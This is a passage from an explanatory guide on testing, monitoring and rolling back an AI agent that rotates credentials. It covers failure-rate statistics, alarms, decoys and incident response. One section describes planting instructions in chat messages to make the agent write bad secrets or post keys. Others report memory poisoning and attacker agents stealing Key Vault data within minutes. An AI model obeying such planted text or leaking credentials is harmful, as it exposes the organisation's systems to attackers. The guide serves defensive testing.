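An agent that gets through 300 trials without a failure could still have a true failure rate above zero, since an agent that rarely fails will often pass 300 times in a row. The usual upper limit is the highest failure rate that would still produce no failures 5% of the time. If the trials are independent and the failure rate is p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ.

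```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05

300 trials:              p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.99%
                         480 writes a year × 0.99% = 4.8 failures a year

at most one failure
in 480 writes:           p = 1/480 = 0.21%
                         n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 1/480) = about 1,440 trials
```

If no trial fails, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. After 300 clean trials, the limit is still almost five failures a year. The agent may fail much less often than that, but 300 trials aren't enough to show it. If the company counts only the 240 writes a year that happen after hours, the limit after 300 trials is 2.4 failures a year, and about 720 trials would lower it to one. At five minutes each, 1,440 trials take 120 hours, which can be split among several copies of the agent.

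One failure in 300 trials raises the limit to about 1.6%, or 7.5 failures a year. Running another 300 after a small fix gives an unreliable agent another chance to pass by luck. An agent that fails once in 200 attempts has a 22% chance of passing one set of 300 and a 53% chance of passing at least one of three. Before testing starts, the company should choose the number of trials and the number of failures it will tolerate, and it should keep the results of every set.

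The trials must also differ from one another. If the testers write 30 conversations and run each ten times, the 300 results may not be independent. In the worst case, the agent handles a given conversation the same way every time, so the effective sample is 30 and the limit rises to 9.5%, or about 46 failures a year. Old messages from the teams' own channel, such as "nearly done, give us ten more minutes", would add variety that a tester might not think of.

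### Why an attacker breaks the calculation

The testers should also plant instructions in the chat messages. For example, they could falsely announce that staging is free, pose as the security team and ask for a second mail login, or ask the agent to post the new key in the channel. The tests should cover leaks because planted text can lead an agent to expose secrets as well as change them, as Microsoft found with Claude Code's GitHub Action. To detect leaks, the testers can have the fake provider issue a canary, a made-up key that appears nowhere else, and then search every log, transcript and error message for it.

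A clean result here is much weaker evidence about future failures, because the calculation depends on next year's messages resembling the test messages, and an attacker will look for one that doesn't. If only one planted message in 1,000 fools the agent, someone who tries 1,000 independently chosen messages has a 63% chance of finding one that works. They can search on a private copy of the model and then send the successful message every night.

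Failures caused by attacks also tend to happen together. Microsoft's *Running OpenClaw safely* (2026) notes that one malicious post on Moltbook, a platform where agents read and post on a schedule, can reach many agents. If a company has ten agents reading the same channel, one message could make all ten fail.

So the trials can put an upper limit on how often the agent makes ordinary mistakes, but not on how often an attacker succeeds. To protect against attacks, the company should assume that the agent will obey the planted text, and rely on the tests in which somebody attempts every forbidden write from the agent's and the tool's accounts. If those writes all fail, an attacker who controls the agent can still ruin a test run but can't reach the live payments key. Planted-text trials are still worth running, because any failure gives the company something to fix.

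### What to log and when to raise an alarm

The scheduler already logs the account, the entry, the grant and the result. To investigate a bad write, people will also need the entry's version number before and after, the provider's public identifier for the key (if it has one), the versions of the model and the tool, and a link to the message that led the agent to conclude that staging was free. None of these reveals the credential. The log shouldn't contain a hash of the credential, because if someone once set a weak mail password by hand, anyone with the log could hash guesses until one matched.

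The company should log who reads the agent's transcripts as well as what the agent writes. Pellera's *Threat Intel Report 2026 May* (2026) describes a flaw that let outsiders watch an agent's stream of events, including every command and its output. In the researchers' tests, routine tasks exposed credentials in plain text. The victim organisation had no log of the connection, so it could not detect the outsider or investigate afterwards.

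Alarms for failed logins won't catch much here. *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke*, a Help Net Security article sponsored by GitGuardian, explains that an outsider with a working credential produces a normal login. But the company expects only two writes a day, both through the scheduler, so it can look for any write that doesn't fit that pattern.

| Event | What it may mean |
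|---|---|
| Either entry has a new version that the scheduler didn't log | Somebody wrote to the store by another route |
| The tool's account requests another entry or operation | A thief has its identity, or the tool has a fault |
| The grants, the Vault policy or the tool's code change without an approved request | Somebody is loosening the rule |
| A provider still lists two active credentials ten minutes after a replacement | The tool didn't cancel the old one |
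| Somebody tries a cancelled credential | An outsider has a copy, or a service hasn't loaded the new value |
| Somebody tries a decoy credential | An outsider is searching for secrets |
| The log has no record for a working day | The agent or the scheduler has stopped |

A decoy is a fake credential that no program uses, so any attempt to use it is suspicious. @IT's *偵察から特権奪取まで「わずか数分」 ARTEXのアーキテクチャを“完全解剖”* reports that Microsoft found decoys were effective against attackers' agents and produced very precise alerts.

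All of these events except the missing record should alert the engineer on call at once. Successful replacements should go in a daily summary, because people miss warnings that arrive among routine messages. Troy Hunt, who runs the breach-notification service Have I Been Pwned, nearly overlooked a Microsoft warning in November 2026 among constant emails about other Azure matters, according to iTnews' *Have I Been Pwned pwned by exploited Azure flaw?*.

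### Five minutes from search to theft

An alert to a person may still come too late. On 5 November 2026, Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* described attackers who used an agent framework called ARTEX to search GitHub for applications' secrets. Their agents then logged in as those applications and acted inside the victims' systems.

Help Net Security reports that, in the fastest case, an agent searched public code, found a working secret, logged in with it and began taking data from Azure Key Vault within five minutes. Partway through, a batch of its requests failed because they used the wrong version of Key Vault's interface. About 28 seconds later, it succeeded with the right version. An engineer alerted at the first error would have had less than half a minute to respond.

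Help Net Security attributes this intrusion to ARTEX, but Cybersecurity360's *Artex* says that Microsoft attributed it only to agent software in general. Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) adds that five minutes was the time in one observed case, not an average. Infosecurity Magazine's *CyberStrikeAI Used to Compromise ISP and Access Customer Data* reports another fast attack that Microsoft has since described, in which attackers with a similar framework queried an internet provider's customer records seven minutes after the first activity Microsoft detected. Two cases can't show how fast a typical attack is, but an on-call engineer who took five minutes to answer would have been too late for the first and would have had two minutes left in the second.

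The scheduler should therefore withdraw the permission itself when any of the urgent alarms goes off, and let a person decide afterwards whether to restore it. The scheduler must also have Vault cancel any identity the replacement tool already holds. Otherwise that identity could keep working for up to 15 minutes after the grant is deleted, three times as long as the whole attack in Microsoft's case. The trigger can be sensitive, because a false alarm would mean only one missed replacement. Automatically cancelling the staging credentials is also reasonable, since only test systems would stop.

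Before relying on this, the company should hold a drill. Somebody sets off a false alarm, and the team times how long Vault takes to reject the tool's next write and how long the provider takes to reject the suspect key.

Even an automatic response may come too late. Eurasia Review's *When Five Minutes Is Too Late* argues that organisations should refuse unauthorised requests where the data is, instead of relying on people to respond faster. In Microsoft's case, the stolen secret gave access to a vault of other secrets. At the invented company, the staging payments key should give a thief access only to a test account, however long the response takes.

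### Undoing a bad write

The order of the repair steps matters if a bad value still gets through, for example if the agent stores a new mail password that an outsider knows.

The first step is to stop the agent, which may otherwise overwrite the repair the next evening. An administrator adds a denial for both entries, cancels any identity the tool holds and saves the transcript. If the agent keeps a memory between sessions, somebody must also inspect and clear it, because instructions planted there could make the agent repeat the bad write after a restart. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reports that researchers at Varonis, a security company, planted instructions in Copilot's memory that survived password changes and cancelled sessions.

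Next, the engineer should find out which programs use the credential, so that the repair doesn't cause an outage. The engineer then sets a good value in staging, usually a new one.

The engineer then cancels the bad value at the provider, a step that is easy to forget once everything works again. In the Azure incident that Hunt nearly missed, Microsoft found the flaw on 18 November and closed it the next day, but credentials that attackers had already taken kept working. Have I Been Pwned let its subscribers decide whether to replace their keys, because a forced change would have broken their systems. To avoid that risk, the engineer normally puts the good value in before cancelling the bad one. If an outsider is using the bad value, the company should cancel it first and accept that staging will send no mail for a while.

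The last step is to check who used the bad value between the write and the cancellation, and what they left behind. Help Net Security recommends looking for new keys, accounts and roles. In one of the ARTEX cases that @IT describes, the attackers added a credential to an application and then gave it the highest administrative role. Cancelling the original secret wouldn't have removed the new credential or the role.

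A supplier may not be able to check this for its customers. Eurasia Review's *The Global Cloud Has A Revocation Problem* describes how ConnectWise, which sells a cloud backup service, cut its connections after attackers compromised them. ConnectWise couldn't determine whether the attackers had left credentials or permissions in each customer's systems, so the customers had to look for themselves. The invented company should likewise get a list of active logins from its mail provider, match each one to an entry in the log, and try the cancelled password to make sure it no longer works.

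### What sends the writes back to a person

The record of the director's decision names events that end the permission early. Each requires different work before the agent may write unattended again.

| Event | What has to happen first |
|---|---|
| A new model | All the trials again, because the old ones measured a different model |
| A new tool, or a change to an existing one | The rule tests, and a fresh set of trials |
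| A changed entry, such as a new name or a new program that depends on it | A new look at the harms, and the rule tests |
| A failed test | A fix, and then the whole set of tests from the start |
| An incident | The full repair, an explanation of the cause and a new signature |
| The expiry date | A review of the logs and a new signature |

A new tool can affect the permission even if it has nothing to do with credentials. Microsoft compares installing a skill, an add-on for an agent, to installing privileged code. A harmless-looking calendar add-on could read the chat channel and change the agent's information about free slots.

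The scheduler can detect most of these events if it stores the approved versions of the model and the tools and refuses to run any others. It can't detect that a colleague has connected the live website to the staging mail account, so somebody has to check both entries, perhaps monthly, and ask the teams who use them.

Withdrawing the permission shouldn't stop the replacements for long. The scheduler rejects every request once the grant has expired, so the company needs a second grant that covers the same two entries but requires a person to approve each write. After an incident, the denial stays in place until the repair is complete, and then the second grant takes effect.

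Retesting the agent after frequent changes could cost more than the arrangement saves. On the earlier assumptions, having a person review the 240 after-hours writes would cost about $1,200 a year. If an engineer spends a day at $100 an hour retesting the agent after each new model, retesting for two new models a year costs $1,600. The company would then be paying extra to use the evening slots, and a shared calendar and a script might be cheaper.
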